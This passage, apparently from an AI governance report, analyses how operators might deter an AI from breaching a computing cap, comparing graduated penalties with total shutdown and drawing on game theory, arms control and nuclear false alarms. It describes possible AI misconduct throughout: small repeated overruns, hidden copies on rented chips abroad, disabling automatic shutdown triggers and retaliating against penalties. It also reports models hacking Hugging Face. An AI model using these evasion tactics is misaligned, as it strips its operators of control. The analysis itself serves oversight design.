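On the grid, a neighbour who falls just short of a strict threshold repeatedly takes the full penalty, and can escape it by contributing slightly more. If the threshold then rises, contributions rise in response. The punisher may also gain from a neighbour's death, because the punisher's offspring can take the empty place.

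With random partners, a strict punisher pays the full cost of punishing people who may never meet that punisher again. A graduated punisher spends little on those who contribute nearly enough. The offender's side matters too. Someone far below a strict threshold gains nothing by contributing a little more, whereas a graduated penalty gets lighter with every small improvement. (Penalties that ignored the size of the contribution did not raise cooperation in either setting.)

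An AI and its operators may deal with each other for years, which makes them more like fixed neighbours and seems to favour the strict response. The strict penalty works on the grid partly because punishers can repeat it while their neighbours adjust. A fixed penalty that the operators can repeat, such as a month's suspension for any overrun, would therefore be a closer match than total shutdown, which happens once and leaves the AI no chance to adjust.

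Couto, Pacheco and Santos (2020), in *Governance of risky public goods under graduated punishment*, used "graduated" to mean that the fine grows with the number of people in a group who fail to contribute, whatever each of them has done before. They based the setting on climate agreements. If too few members contribute, everyone in the group may lose what they have left. Some contributors also pay a tax towards an institution that fines non-contributors, and the institution works only if enough people fund it.

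The fine and the tax are fixed in the strict version, while in the graduated version both rise as more members don't contribute, most steeply around the number that puts the group in danger. Averaged across all possible numbers of non-contributors, the fine and the tax are the same in both versions. When the risk of collective loss was low, groups reached their goal more than three times as often with graduated fines and taxes as with fixed ones.

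Graduated fines alone increased the number of contributors but did little to increase the number who paid for the institution. Increasing that number required graduated taxes, because supporters then paid very little when nearly everyone complied.

A fine can't depend on the number of offenders when there is only one AI. The result about taxes is more useful, since operators also have to keep paying for enforcement and are more likely to do so if it costs little while the AI complies. A response ladder may not keep that cost low, because monitors and controls that can switch off chips selectively cost money even in years without a breach.

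### Mild and severe fines in the laboratory

The snowdrift game takes its name from two drivers stuck on either side of a snowdrift, each of whom would like the other to shovel. In *If Cooperation Is Likely Punish Mildly*, Jiang, Perc and Szolnoki (2013) had students play it in groups of five. After each round, a cooperator could pay 1 unit to fine every defector in the group. The fine was 2 units in some sessions and 4 in others.

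When cooperating cost little, cooperation rates under the two fines were statistically indistinguishable, at between 65% and 89%. Average earnings were lower under the larger fine, at roughly 3.1 to 3.4 units per round, compared with 3.4 to 3.6 under the smaller one.

When cooperating was expensive, 50% of players cooperated two rounds in a row under the severe fine, compared with 27% under the mild one. The share who defected twice in a row was 22% under the severe fine and 50% under the mild one. The mild fine increased cooperation, but it left players poorer on average than they would have been without the power to punish.

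Becker's condition would predict much of this pattern. Once a penalty exceeds the temptation, making it larger adds cost without adding deterrence, and a penalty well below the temptation can impose costs without stopping most offenders. The experiment therefore tests how heavy a penalty should be, not whether penalties should escalate, since each fine stayed the same however often a player defected.

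*Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources* (van Klingeren and Buskens, 2023) used a laboratory game about a shared resource to compare strict penalties with penalties that depended on how often a player had offended before. The graduated penalties were more effective in the long term. This is the nearest experimental match to the ladder in the computing example, where a second alarm brings the AI a heavier penalty than the first. The experiment only partly supported the idea that penalties work better when players choose them than when someone else imposes them.

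Researchers dispute how much punishment itself contributes to cooperation in such games. Players often cooperate more when they can punish, but Raihani and Bshary (2019) point out in *Punishment* that players may simply be responding to other people's cooperation. In several experiments that accounted for whether a defector's partner had cooperated in the previous round, punishment had no additional effect. In others, people who were punished cooperated less afterwards.

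Part of the trouble may be that players distrust the punisher's motives. A punishment that hurts the target more than the punisher also improves the punisher's relative position, so it can look like an attack by a competitor. Raihani and Bshary suggest that institutions can make punishment more effective by limiting this competitive motive. A response fixed in advance leaves less room for it than retaliation by an angry partner does, which is an advantage if the AI cares about motives. The operators would lose some of that advantage if they used the 2,000 chips freed by a lower cap for their own projects.

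### Short jail terms on probation

Courts have tried modest but reliable penalties on people who had broken the law. Under ordinary probation in Hawaii, violations could pile up for a long time before a judge revoked probation and imposed a long prison term. The HOPE programme replaced this with frequent random drug tests and a few days in jail soon after each violation. In Becker's terms, HOPE raised the chance of a penalty and lowered its size.

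In a 2009 evaluation, Angela Hawken and Mark Kleiman randomly assigned 493 probationers to HOPE or ordinary probation. Within a year, police had arrested 21% of the HOPE group for new crimes, compared with 47% of the others. HOPE probationers failed 13% of their drug tests, compared with 46% for the others. Judges revoked probation about half as often in the HOPE group, so the frequent small penalties seem to have spared some people this larger one.

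A larger trial, reported by Pamela Lattimore and colleagues in 2016, did not reproduce the result. It included more than 1,500 probationers at four sites in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas. HOPE reduced drug-related arrests but did not significantly reduce arrests overall, and it made no difference to new convictions. This trial should count for more than the one in Hawaii because it was bigger and covered several places. The results may differ because HOPE helps most where ordinary probation is lax, as it was in Hawaii.

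The trials give designers reason to be cautious about the popular claim that the certainty of a penalty matters more than its severity. They don't support relying on severity alone either, because both groups still faced prison for serious or persistent violations.

### One AI in place of many villagers

A village can judge its penalties by their average effect. If 5% of 500 villagers each take an extra load of wood, the forest loses 25 loads, and the council can raise the fine next year if that is too many. But if a single AI has a 5% chance of copying itself onto 40,000 rented chips, its operators may not get a chance to adjust the penalty afterwards. Running many copies of the AI does not help much if they share the same aims and reasoning, since whatever leads one copy to break the agreement is likely to lead the others to break it too.

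Villagers were also weak compared with the village. Japanese households feared ostracism because they needed their neighbours and could not easily leave. FAO notes that the threat has probably lost much of its force as people have become more mobile. For an AI, the equivalent of mobility is computing power that its operators do not control. A cut to 8,000 chips matters much less to an AI with a reserve abroad than to one that depends on the operators' data centres.

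Most people in these games and institutions are at least partly willing to comply. Pedrazzini, Gurtner and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring individual and organizational factors influencing cooperation in commons*, report that about a third of the participants in social dilemma experiments are purely selfish, and around half adjust their cooperation to what others contribute. A token fine can be enough to reassure the second group, for the reasons Ostrom gave. If an AI is the only party under a cap, it has no fellow members to be reassured about, but it may still care whether the operators keep their side of the agreement.

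If the AI turns out to resemble the selfish third, the evidence for leniency is mostly irrelevant. A villager loses some standing by apologising publicly, which is why a council can accept an apology in place of a fine, but an AI may lose nothing by apologising. The findings about monitoring and the size of the temptation would still apply, because they depend less on goodwill.

The offences in these studies were mostly small enough for the community to survive several of them. That supports a light first penalty for running 200 extra chips, which the operators can detect and reverse. The studies offer little evidence about how to penalise a first breach that could put the AI beyond the operators' reach. Communities also did not always start with the lightest penalty. In Marovo, in the Solomon Islands, poachers usually face a talking-to, public shame or a demand for compensation, but people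 who fish with dynamite may face the police, a court case and a heavy fine.

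## Would the threatened response be carried out?

The calculations so far assumed an AI that believes every threat. An AI with doubts about its operators will discount the penalty, and it will probably discount a drastic penalty more than a mild one. Let c be its estimate of the chance that the announced response really follows an alarm. This is the threat's credibility, and the condition for deterring a breach worth g becomes

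g < p × c × F

In the earlier example, the AI's expected loss from a breach is 9.5 if it fully believes the shutdown threat. If it thinks only one alarm in five would lead to shutdown, the expected loss drops to 1.9. With a penalty half as heavy that it considers 90% likely, the expected loss is about 4.3. Shutdown deters the AI more only if it thinks shutdown is more than half as likely as the milder penalty.

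Whether the operators would go through with shutdown depends on how much harm it would do compared with ignoring the breach. Suppose that shutting down the AI would do 100 units of harm to the people who rely on it, that ignoring a 200-chip overrun would do 1, and that ignoring a copy on 40,000 rented chips would do 500. Operators who weigh only these harms will shut the AI down for the copy but not for the overrun. Letting a breach pass also weakens later threats, but that effect would have to be very large to justify shutdown for the overrun. Now suppose people come to depend on the AI so much that shutdown would do 1,000 units of harm. The same operators would no longer shut it down for the copy either, even though the agreement is unchanged.

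The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) set out the underlying problem in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. A threat is meant to prevent an act. If the act happens anyway, carrying out the threat usually just adds to the damage. Because a threat that works never has to be carried out, Schelling thought its size was a defect only when the other side found it "too awful to be real" and ignored it. Leaving room for judgement makes the threat even less believable, because both sides will want to use that room to avoid the penalty. After an overrun of 200 chips, for example, the operators and the AI would both prefer to attribute it to a metering error.

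### Salami tactics

*Salami Tactics* (Maass, 2021) recounts how Mátyás Rákosi, the leader of Hungary's Communists in the late 1940s, claimed to have beaten his rivals by getting them to abandon ever larger parts of their own party, like slices of salami. The term "salami tactics" now covers any series of breaches that are each too small to be worth the threatened response. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling gives the example of a child who is told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in it, then stands up, then wades, and soon his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

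An AI facing an all-or-nothing response could do the same. It runs on 10,200 chips for a month and blames a scheduling error. If nothing happens, it runs on 10,400 the next month. After 50 months it has double its allotment, and no month's overrun was much larger than the last. Maass lists costly retaliation and the ability to calm fears about what comes next among the conditions that make salami tactics attractive. The all-or-nothing design creates the first condition, and an AI that apologises for each overrun can help create the second.

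*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds the same weakness in a proposal for the United States and China to deter each other's most dangerous AI projects by threatening sabotage. Progress towards fully automated AI research is gradual, so it is hard to say when a project has crossed the threshold. MIRI divides credibility into capability and will, and suggests that an escalation ladder might help with will, because a state shows its determination by carrying out the lesser measures first.

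Schelling had similarly suggested that if a threat can be split into a series of smaller ones, the threatener can punish the first few breaches to show that it will punish later ones. His example was foreign aid. Ending all aid would hurt both governments, so the recipient doubts that it will happen. A threat to cut aid slightly for each small misuse of funds is easier to believe, and if the recipient doubts it at first, a few cuts may persuade it without doing much damage.

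A graduated response works only if both the offence and the penalty come in small units. Chip use does, but an AI successfully copying itself abroad is closer to a single event. The AI has to prepare for that, however, for instance by opening accounts with foreign chip-rental firms, and the operators can penalize those preparations. Schelling gave the example of a man who wants to kick a dog and faces a modest punishment for each step he takes towards it.

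He also saw some use in a reputation for being occasionally unreasonable. If the AI cannot predict which small overrun will lead to shutdown, every small overrun carries some risk. But operators who depend on the AI would lose a lot by building that reputation.

### After detection, what?

Even an undisputed breach may go unanswered. The strategist Fred Iklé examined this problem in a RAND memorandum, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), and in "After Detection, What?" (*Foreign Affairs*, January 1961), when the debate was mostly about how to detect violations. According to the extracts in Roberts (2001), *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question*, Iklé argued that detection will not deter a country that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" the reaction. A capable AI might discourage a response by making itself hard to do without, circumvent it by keeping chips abroad,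 and absorb it by finishing its most valuable computations early.

Iklé expected the injured side to hesitate, because it might have long-term policies that seemed more promising than punishing a violation that had already succeeded. He also distinguished measures that merely restore the situation before the agreement from measures that punish. Restoration is a weak deterrent, because a violator loses nothing if it is caught and gains if it isn't. Cutting the AI back from 10,200 chips to 10,000 and deleting the extra work is only restoration, so without a further penalty the AI would try any breach it had some chance of hiding. A rung therefore has to take away more than the AI gained from the breach, as the second rung does when it removes 2,000 chips for a month.

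Punishing a breach also burdens the punisher. In Iklé's setting, the injured country had to spend more on defence and risk a sharper arms race. That burden is harder to accept when several parties must act together and the breach harmed only one of them. Roberts noted that Middle Eastern countries took little interest in North Korea's nuclear violations, as did East Asian countries in Iraq's. He added that some governments must find it more convenient to dispute American evidence of cheating than to act on it. If three companies host the AI and only one has suffered, the other two have a similar reason to question the alarm.

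Sometimes the operators will want the AI to undo a breach, for example by revealing where its hidden copies are. Total shutdown is badly suited to this, because an AI that has been shut down can't reveal anything. Schelling recalled a film in which a pirate captain holds a knife to a captive's throat to find out where the money is, until his mate points out that a dead man can't tell him. Pressure that continues until the AI complies works better. In June 1945 French troops occupied part of northern Italy against Allied plans and announced that they would treat any attempt to remove them as hostile. President Truman cut off supplies to the French army until the troops withdrew, which they did. Operators could similarly limit an AI to 1,000 chips until it reveals where the copies are. This works only while the AI depends on its operators' chips, as the French army depended entirely on American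 supplies.

### Leaving something to chance

Schelling's best-known answer to unbelievable threats was to threaten a risk of disaster instead of certain disaster. If one of two people in a boat says "row, or I'll drown us both", the other won't believe it. Rocking the boat is more convincing, because it might tip over even if neither person wants it to. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance. On this view, Western forces in Europe were a series of trip wires, each with some chance of setting off general war, and the chance grew as an invader went further. If the threatened risk is 1 in 20 and the enemy goes ahead anyway, the threatener still has a 19 in 20 chance of avoiding the war.

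For the computing cap, this suggests a design between the two main ones. The penalty is always total shutdown, but its probability rises with the size of the breach, perhaps from 5% for 200 extra chips to 100% for a copy abroad. That gives the AI a reason to prefer small breaches to large ones without any intermediate penalties, but it does very little to deter the smallest breaches. The AI loses less than 0.5 on average from a 5% chance of shutdown after an alarm, and deterring a small breach worth 6 would take a chance of more than 63%. Schelling acknowledged that reducing the risk for one side reduces it for the other.

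In a nuclear crisis, the risk comes from panic, accidents and misunderstandings that neither side fully controls. Data centres rarely shut down because of a misunderstanding, so the operators would have to hold a lottery and then obey the result. If the result was a shutdown after an overrun of 200 chips, they would be as tempted to ignore it as any other excessive penalty.

### Taking the decision away from people

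Automating the response is the obvious remedy, because it gives the operators no chance to change their minds. Schelling cited the time lock on a bank vault, which makes threatening the staff pointless, and trucks marked to show that the driver does not control the alarm. Kahn objected to the Doomsday Machine because nobody could control it, but that lack of control would also make the threat believable.

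Automation makes a threat to an AI credible only if the AI knows about the mechanism, can't disable it, and believes that people won't switch it off. The first two conditions conflict to some extent. Operators could demonstrate the trigger on a spare group of chips, but the more they reveal about how it works, the more they help an AI that wants to defeat it. The third is hard to meet because anyone who can install an automatic response can usually remove it, and the pressure to do so will be greatest when an expensive shutdown looks likely.

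Suppose the AI thinks there is a 90% chance that the mechanism works as announced, an 80% chance that the AI could not disable it and a 70% chance that nobody would override it. If these are independent, c is about 50%, and the expected loss from a breach under the shutdown threat falls from 9.5 to 4.8. Automation can also support the lower rungs, and people have less reason to override a month with fewer chips than a shutdown.

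In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested whether automation makes nuclear threats more credible. They asked people in Britain to imagine that Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against its forces. Respondents first read a vague form of the warning, then an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon. In one version of the threat, President Putin would decide whether to carry it out, and in the other, an AI system would launch automatically.

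In the first experiment, with 800 members of the public, automation raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by about 12 percentage points. It also raised the share strongly opposed to crossing Russia's line from 11% to 20%. A second experiment, with about 1,060 people, left out the statement that a computer would make the final decision. Automation still made the threat more credible, but its effect on willingness to cross the line was no longer statistically significant.

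The third experiment involved 117 Members of Parliament. They put the chance of nuclear use at 38.5% if Putin decided and 39.1% if the launch was automatic, a difference that was not significant. But their support for crossing the line was about 9 points lower when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar system, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify.

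These results support automation only modestly. In the scenario, intelligence agencies had confirmed that the system was switched on, but an AI would have to judge for itself whether the mechanism worked and would last. Stating the threat clearly also seems to matter at least as much as automating it. In the first experiment, 35% of respondents thought nuclear use was likely after the vague warning, and 56% did after an explicit one.

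### Iran and the snapback

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a penalty, known as snapback, that was nearly all-or-nothing and nearly automatic. Iran accepted tight limits on its nuclear programme, and in return the United Nations and other parties lifted sanctions. If Iran broke the deal, a party could notify the UN Security Council, and all the earlier UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a new resolution to keep them lifted. Permanent members can normally veto sanctions, but here a veto could only block the resolution that would keep them lifted, so Russia and China could not stop the process.

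Critics quickly noticed that the deal had no lesser penalties than this one. One commentary from the Washington Institute, an American think tank, compared the deal to a legal code with the death penalty for every crime, from misdemeanours to felonies. A later piece from the institute added that virtually all crimes go unpunished under such a code, and claimed that the deal's first two years had borne this out. The former American negotiator Dennis Ross expected Iran to cheat in small ways, call it a mistake and promise to stop. He wanted a penalty for every transgression, however small.

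Ed Levine, writing in defense of the deal for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, rejected the critics' assumption that snapback was the only way to enforce it. Sanction Law (2024) points out that the United States could also restore some or all of its own sanctions. So lesser penalties were possible, but the deal did not say which penalty would follow which violation. Governments would decide whether to impose them, and Iran could not know in advance what they would decide.

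Later events are a poor test of the design, because the United States abandoned the deal in 2018 while Iran was still complying. Davenport (2025) reports in *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* that Iran kept to its commitments at first but later resumed prohibited activities. By June 2025 it had 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, far above the deal's limit of 3.67%. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear facilities that month, before the UN penalty had been used.

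France, Germany and the United Kingdom finally triggered snapback on 28 August 2025, calling Iran's violations "clear and deliberate", as Arms Control Today reported. Their right to do so was due to expire in October. They used the 30 days to bargain, offering to extend the deadline if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its inspection obligations and dealt with its stock of highly enriched uranium. On 9 September Iran agreed with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to restart cooperation, but the Europeans objected that the arrangement set no dates for access to the bombed sites.

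On 19 September, only four of the Council's 15 members voted to keep the sanctions lifted. A week later the Council rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay by nine votes to four, with two abstentions, according to the Jewish Virtual Library. The sanctions returned on 28 September. Iran said it would stay in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but suspend its new arrangement with the IAEA, according to Davenport. It also denied that the snapback was valid and declared that all nuclear restrictions would end on 18 October, as Iran International reported.

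The automatic part of the mechanism worked, since two attempts to stop the sanctions failed. Governments hesitated earlier, at the notification step, which still required one of them to decide that a violation was worth the full penalty. For years no government still in the deal did so, and the approaching deadline may have forced the choice. An automatic response to an AI would remove that step, but the system's operators would probably be just as reluctant and might raise the alarm threshold or disconnect the trigger. The penalty also led Iran to withdraw the cooperation with inspectors that the other parties wanted.

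### What the top rung costs people

Total shutdown is fairly simple if every copy of the AI runs in a data centre that its operators control, but much harder once copies have spread. In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Michael Vermeer (2025) examined three measures that the United States might take alone against an AI that had spread around the world and threatened catastrophe.

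One option was to detonate nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere so that the electromagnetic pulse would damage electronics below. Vermeer roughly estimated that 50 to 100 detonations would cover the contiguous United States with a strong pulse, and that about 150 would cover a tenth of the world's land. Ordinary building materials might still protect many computers. The pulse could also cripple the power and communications that people would need to fight the AI, and other nuclear powers could mistake the detonations for an attack.

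Shutting down the internet would disrupt finance, public safety and industrial control systems, and it might not work. The United States could try to disable the servers that translate website names into numerical addresses, since American organisations run most of them. But stored copies of their records would keep most of the system working for about a day, and an AI could use the addresses directly. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and important groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but private networks and satellites would remain. Even a successful shutdown would contain the AI without removing it. Vermeer's third option, specialised software that competes with the AI for computing power or hunts it down, is still speculative and could itself get out of control.

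Vermeer left out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, but thought they would probably be better where the targets are known. The estimates therefore apply to the worst breach, after the AI has escaped. A threat of shutdown is hard to believe for 200 extra chips because it is out of proportion, and for a worldwide escape because shutdown may be ruinous or impossible. The threat is most credible against serious breaches that the operators can still contain.

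At least one company has shown that it will accept a partial stop. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused some AI training for two weeks, after its models hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error, remained on hold. Smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued.

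OpenAI said the new safeguards came at "great cost" and would add about 20% to the computing needed for some parts of training. Outside experts put the computing cost of investigating the hack at $4 million to $15 million. The pause shows that a company will accept a costly stop when its customers can keep using its products. It was not a penalty under an agreement with an AI, and it does not show that a pause would deter one.

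OpenAI also adopted a rule for later alerts. Automated monitors are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they must pause the training run or test. As with snapback, the response goes ahead unless somebody finds a reason to stop it in time, so hesitation is less likely to prevent it. But the rule only requires a pause, which is mild enough that staff might follow it.

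The operators of the AI in the running example could make a severe rung less harmful to the public by taking away only the chips that the AI uses for its own projects. If those projects are what it values, losing them permanently would hurt it about as much as shutdown, while people could keep using the rest of its work. The operators would need to tell the two kinds of work apart and stop the AI from hiding one inside the other.

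### Do light penalties teach the AI that the top is a bluff?

Graduated responses can also lack credibility. An AI that has received ten notices and nothing worse may conclude that its operators will never do more than send notices. Schelling expected the opposite, that early penalties would make later ones more believable. Which effect early penalties have depends largely on how much the operators lose by imposing them.

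Suppose the AI thinks its operators are equally likely to be firm or soft. Firm operators carry out every response the agreement calls for. Soft operators always send notices, because they lose nothing by doing so, but they carry out a cut in chips only half the time, because they lose output too. After ten notices, the AI still thinks there is a 50% chance that its operators are firm. One cut raises that to 67%, and a second raises it to 80%. If the operators skip a required cut, the AI knows they are soft.

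Operators who have only an all-or-nothing response have no low-stakes way to show that they will carry it out. At the first alarm, they must decide whether to shut down the whole system, possibly over 200 chips. If they do not, the AI learns that they will not do what they announced, at least for small breaches.

The objection still partly applies to the most severe responses. Operators who readily cut chips might never be willing to shut the AI down, because they would lose much more by doing so, and the AI could learn exactly how far they will go. The most severe response that the AI expects them to carry out must therefore be enough to deter serious breaches by itself. Suppose the AI values its future at 19 when it has 10,000 chips, and that this value is proportional to the number of chips. A permanent cut to 1,000 chips would then mean a loss of 17.1, nine tenths of the loss from shutdown.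 A cut lasting a month or two would mean a far smaller loss.

The rules for moving up the ladder also matter, because an AI can use salami tactics against it. If the operators clear the AI's record every month, it can exceed the cap once a month indefinitely and never receive more than a notice. The operators can prevent this by counting breaches over several years and making the second rung automatic, so that nobody has to decide each time whether another 200 chips are worth a confrontation.

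## What does each response do when the alarm is false?

Suppose the monitor has a 0.1% chance of raising a false alarm on each day that the AI complies. The chance of a full year without a false alarm is 0.999^365, or about 69%. Under the all-or-nothing response, an AI that never breaks the agreement therefore has about a 31% chance of being permanently shut down within a year, and about an 84% chance within five years. To bring the yearly chance down to 1%, the operators would need a monitor that raises a false alarm on only about one day in 36,000.

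The ladder in the running example reaches total shutdown at the fourth alarm. If the count resets each year, the chance of four false alarms in a year is about 1 in 1,800. If the operators keep counting for five years to block salami tactics, such as exceeding the cap once a month for ever, false alarms also accumulate, and the chance of a mistaken shutdown within those five years is about 11%. The ladder gives even less protection against a false alarm about 40,000 rented chips, because that alarm goes straight to the third rung, where a compliant AI would lose its outside connections and nine tenths of its chips.

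### How much an alarm proves

Most of a monitor's alarms can be false even if it raises a false alarm on only one day in 1,000. Suppose the AI commits a breach on one day in 10,000 and the monitor catches 90% of breaches, rather than the 50% in the earlier examples. In 100,000 days, there would be 10 breaches, 9 correct alarms and about 100 false alarms. Only about 8% of the alarms (9 in 109) would be correct.

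If a second, independent check also raises an alarm, the probability of a breach rises from the 8% above to about 99%. An alarm is 900 times as likely on a day with a breach as on a day without one (0.9 / 0.001), so each independent alarm multiplies the odds of a breach by 900. The odds start at 1 to 9,999, rise to about 0.09 to 1 after one alarm, and reach about 81 to 1 after two.

These figures depend on how often the AI really breaks the agreement. If it does so on one day in 100, a single alarm is right about 90% of the time. Operators with good reason to distrust the AI therefore need less confirmation than other operators.

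In the earlier example, shutdown did 100 units of harm and ignoring a copy abroad did 500, so shutdown is worthwhile only if the alarm has more than a 20% chance of being right. A single alarm with an 8% chance doesn't justify shutdown even for this very serious breach, but two independent alarms easily do. The operators can cut the AI off from outside networks for a day while they run the second check. If that does 5 units of harm and would stop the copying, it is worth doing whenever the chance of a real breach is above 1%.

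Requiring two independent checks to raise an alarm is also the best defence of the all-or-nothing response against the charge of fragility, because a mistaken shutdown would then happen on only one day in a million, or in about 0.04% of years. But each check misses a tenth of breaches, so both together catch only 81%. Requiring a second alarm keeps most of the detection rate only if the second check is good at finding breaches. If each check caught half of all breaches, requiring both would lower the share caught to 25% and the expected loss from a breach under the shutdown threat from 9.5 to 4.75.

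### Checks that fail together

The 99% figure is too high if the same fault can set off both checks. Suppose one false alarm in ten comes from a shared fault, such as a broken electricity meter that feeds both checks the same reading. Two alarms together are then right only about 45% of the time. Even if only one false alarm in a hundred has a shared cause, the figure is 88%.

Forgery is worse, because a forger will try to fool every check at once. A rival company or another AI system might plant job records on rented chips to make it look as if the AI had copied itself there. If two checks rely on those records, the second adds no protection against the forgery. An automatic response makes forgery more tempting, since the forger only has to fool the sensors, not a person who might ask who benefits from the alarm.

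The best-documented false alarms come from nuclear warning systems. In June 1980, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, a computer at the North American air defence command (NORAD) was sending routine messages about the number of missiles detected, which was normally zero. A faulty 46-cent chip replaced some of the zeros with twos, so the messages reported 2 and then 200 missiles launched from submarines. The same computer supplied both the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon's command centre, so agreement between their screens would have been weak evidence of an attack.

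Repeating an observation doesn't help either if the fault is still there. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that the computers produced almost the same warning three days later.

The Soviet Union had a similar failure on 26 September 1983, when its new warning satellites reported five American missile launches, one after another. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) argue in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that the likely cause was sunlight reflecting off high clouds above a missile base in Montana. The sun, the base and the satellite had lined up, and different clouds caught the light in turn. Anyone who treated the five reports as independent would have been practically certain of an attack. The following year the Soviet Union apparently assigned another satellite to watch the same missile fields from a very different angle, so that reflections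 could not blind both satellites at once.

For the computing cap, a second electricity meter is therefore a poor check on the first. A physical inspection of the data centre or a foreign chip-rental firm's billing records would be better, because a fault in the meter can't affect either.

### What a pause was worth

The 1980 warnings followed a more dramatic one on 9 November 1979, when test software simulating a Soviet attack somehow got into NORAD's live warning display. Ten fighter aircraft and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. There was also a lesser false alert on 28 May 1980, so an automatic response triggered by NORAD's warnings alone could have gone off four times in seven months.

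In November and again in June, people compared the warnings with the radars and satellites, which showed no attack. Robert Gates, a later CIA director, described how close one of these checks came to the deadline. A military aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report about 250 Soviet missiles, and then rang again to say there were 2,200. One minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, the aide rang a third time and said that other warning systems had detected nothing. Carter would have had between three and seven minutes to order retaliation. (The National Security Archive places the call in November 1979, while Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980.)

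During these checks in June 1980, bomber crews boarded their aircraft and started the engines, which made the bombers harder to destroy on the ground. When the sensors showed nothing, the crews could switch the engines off. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter to expect more false alerts, but said the people reading the data would prevent any "irretrievable actions".

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, thought officials took too much comfort from this. If Soviet missile tests had happened at the same time, or if relations with Moscow had been worse, officers might have launched the bombers or gone further. A pause helps only if the people using it can get better evidence and are willing to believe it.

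In 1983 the evidence was less clear. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, recalled in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* that the satellite system rated the reliability of its alert as "highest". Radar operators told him they saw no missiles, but his instructions were to rely on the computer. He thought the odds that the alert was real were about even, and reported a malfunction anyway. He knew he was right only 23 minutes later, when nothing had exploded. According to Forden and colleagues, he had reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with just five missiles. He weighed the alarm against his judgement of what a real attack would look like. An automatic response can do this only if its designers anticipated the case.

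Petrov probably deserves less credit for saving the world than popular accounts give him. The BBC describes immediate retaliation as Soviet protocol, but the National Security Archive (2019) notes that Soviet strategy is largely undocumented and that the role of launching on warning in that strategy is uncertain. His case is still good evidence that an automated alert can be wrong even when the system assigns it very high confidence.

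An automatic system can include a check of this kind. The semi-automatic Soviet system known as Perimeter, developed in the 1980s, could launch a nuclear strike only under conditions such as nuclear explosions combined with lost contact with the leadership. Clouds might be mistaken for a missile launch, but they are unlikely to also cut telephone lines and shake the ground. An automatic shutdown could similarly require several different kinds of evidence of a breach.

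### Punishment that ends

False alarms are especially damaging to the grim trigger strategy, because a single mistake ends cooperation for good. If both players use it and each player's move goes wrong one time in eight, they have a better than even chance of reaching permanent defection within three rounds.

False alarms also weaken the threat. Suppose each period in the earlier examples is a month. The monitor has about a 3% chance of raising a false alarm in any month. If every alarm leads to permanent shutdown, a compliant AI's future is worth about 12 to it instead of 19, because a false alarm will probably cut that future short. The AI therefore has less to lose by breaking the agreement. It may also have a reason to act before a false alarm happens, which is a separate problem.

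Economists met the same difficulty in explaining cartels. Firms in a cartel agree to limit output to keep prices high, but each can gain by secretly producing more. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modeled firms that can see the market price but not one another's output. The price falls when a firm cheats, but also when demand is weak. If it falls below an agreed trigger price, all the firms return to ordinary competition for a fixed number of periods and then resume the cartel.

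In the model, no firm ever cheats, so every firm knows that a low price must be due to weak demand. They all carry out the punishment anyway. If they let the low price pass, each would see that it could produce more without consequence, and the cartel would collapse. Punishment therefore has to follow false alarms to deter real breaches, but it doesn't have to be permanent. In Green and Porter's example, a cartel has a 2.5% chance each week of triggering a ten-week punishment, and it spends about ten weeks a year in punishment. Those figures are close to Porter's estimates for the American rail freight cartel of the 1880s.

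The formula carries over to an AI that gains 1 for every month it runs and nothing while the operators suspend it. Let δ be its discount factor, q the monthly chance of a false alarm, and T − 1 the length of the suspension in months. The value of complying, including the current month, is

V = 1 / (1 − δ + q(δ − δ^T))

A suspension costs the AI (δ − δ^T) × V. A breach raises the chance of suspension from q to p, so the AI complies if its gain g satisfies

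g < (p − q) × (δ − δ^T) × V

With δ at 0.95, q at 3% and p at 90%, a 12-month suspension is just long enough to deter a breach worth 6. The AI's future is then worth about 15, compared with 12 under permanent shutdown. Even so, an AI that never broke the agreement would spend about a quarter of its time suspended. Shortening the punishment reduces the harm from each false alarm, but false alarms only become less frequent if the alarm itself improves.

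Operators should be able to do better than Green and Porter's cartel, because they know which AI the alarm is about and can investigate it. The firms in the cartel learned only the price, so they could not single out a cheat, and every punishment hurt them all.

### Forgiving strategies

Another way to cope with mistakes is to overlook some of them. Tit-for-tat, a strategy for repeated games, starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. If two players use it and one defects by mistake, they take turns retaliating until another mistake interrupts them. Generous tit-for-tat avoids this by sometimes cooperating after a defection. If both players cooperate a third of the time after a defection, one mistake leads to two retaliations on average.

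An agreement with an AI could fall into such a cycle if the AI treated an undeserved penalty as a breach by the operators and retaliated, for example by withholding work. But if operators forgive by ignoring a third of all alarms at random, the expected penalty falls by a third, and they have to make each penalty 50% heavier to restore it.

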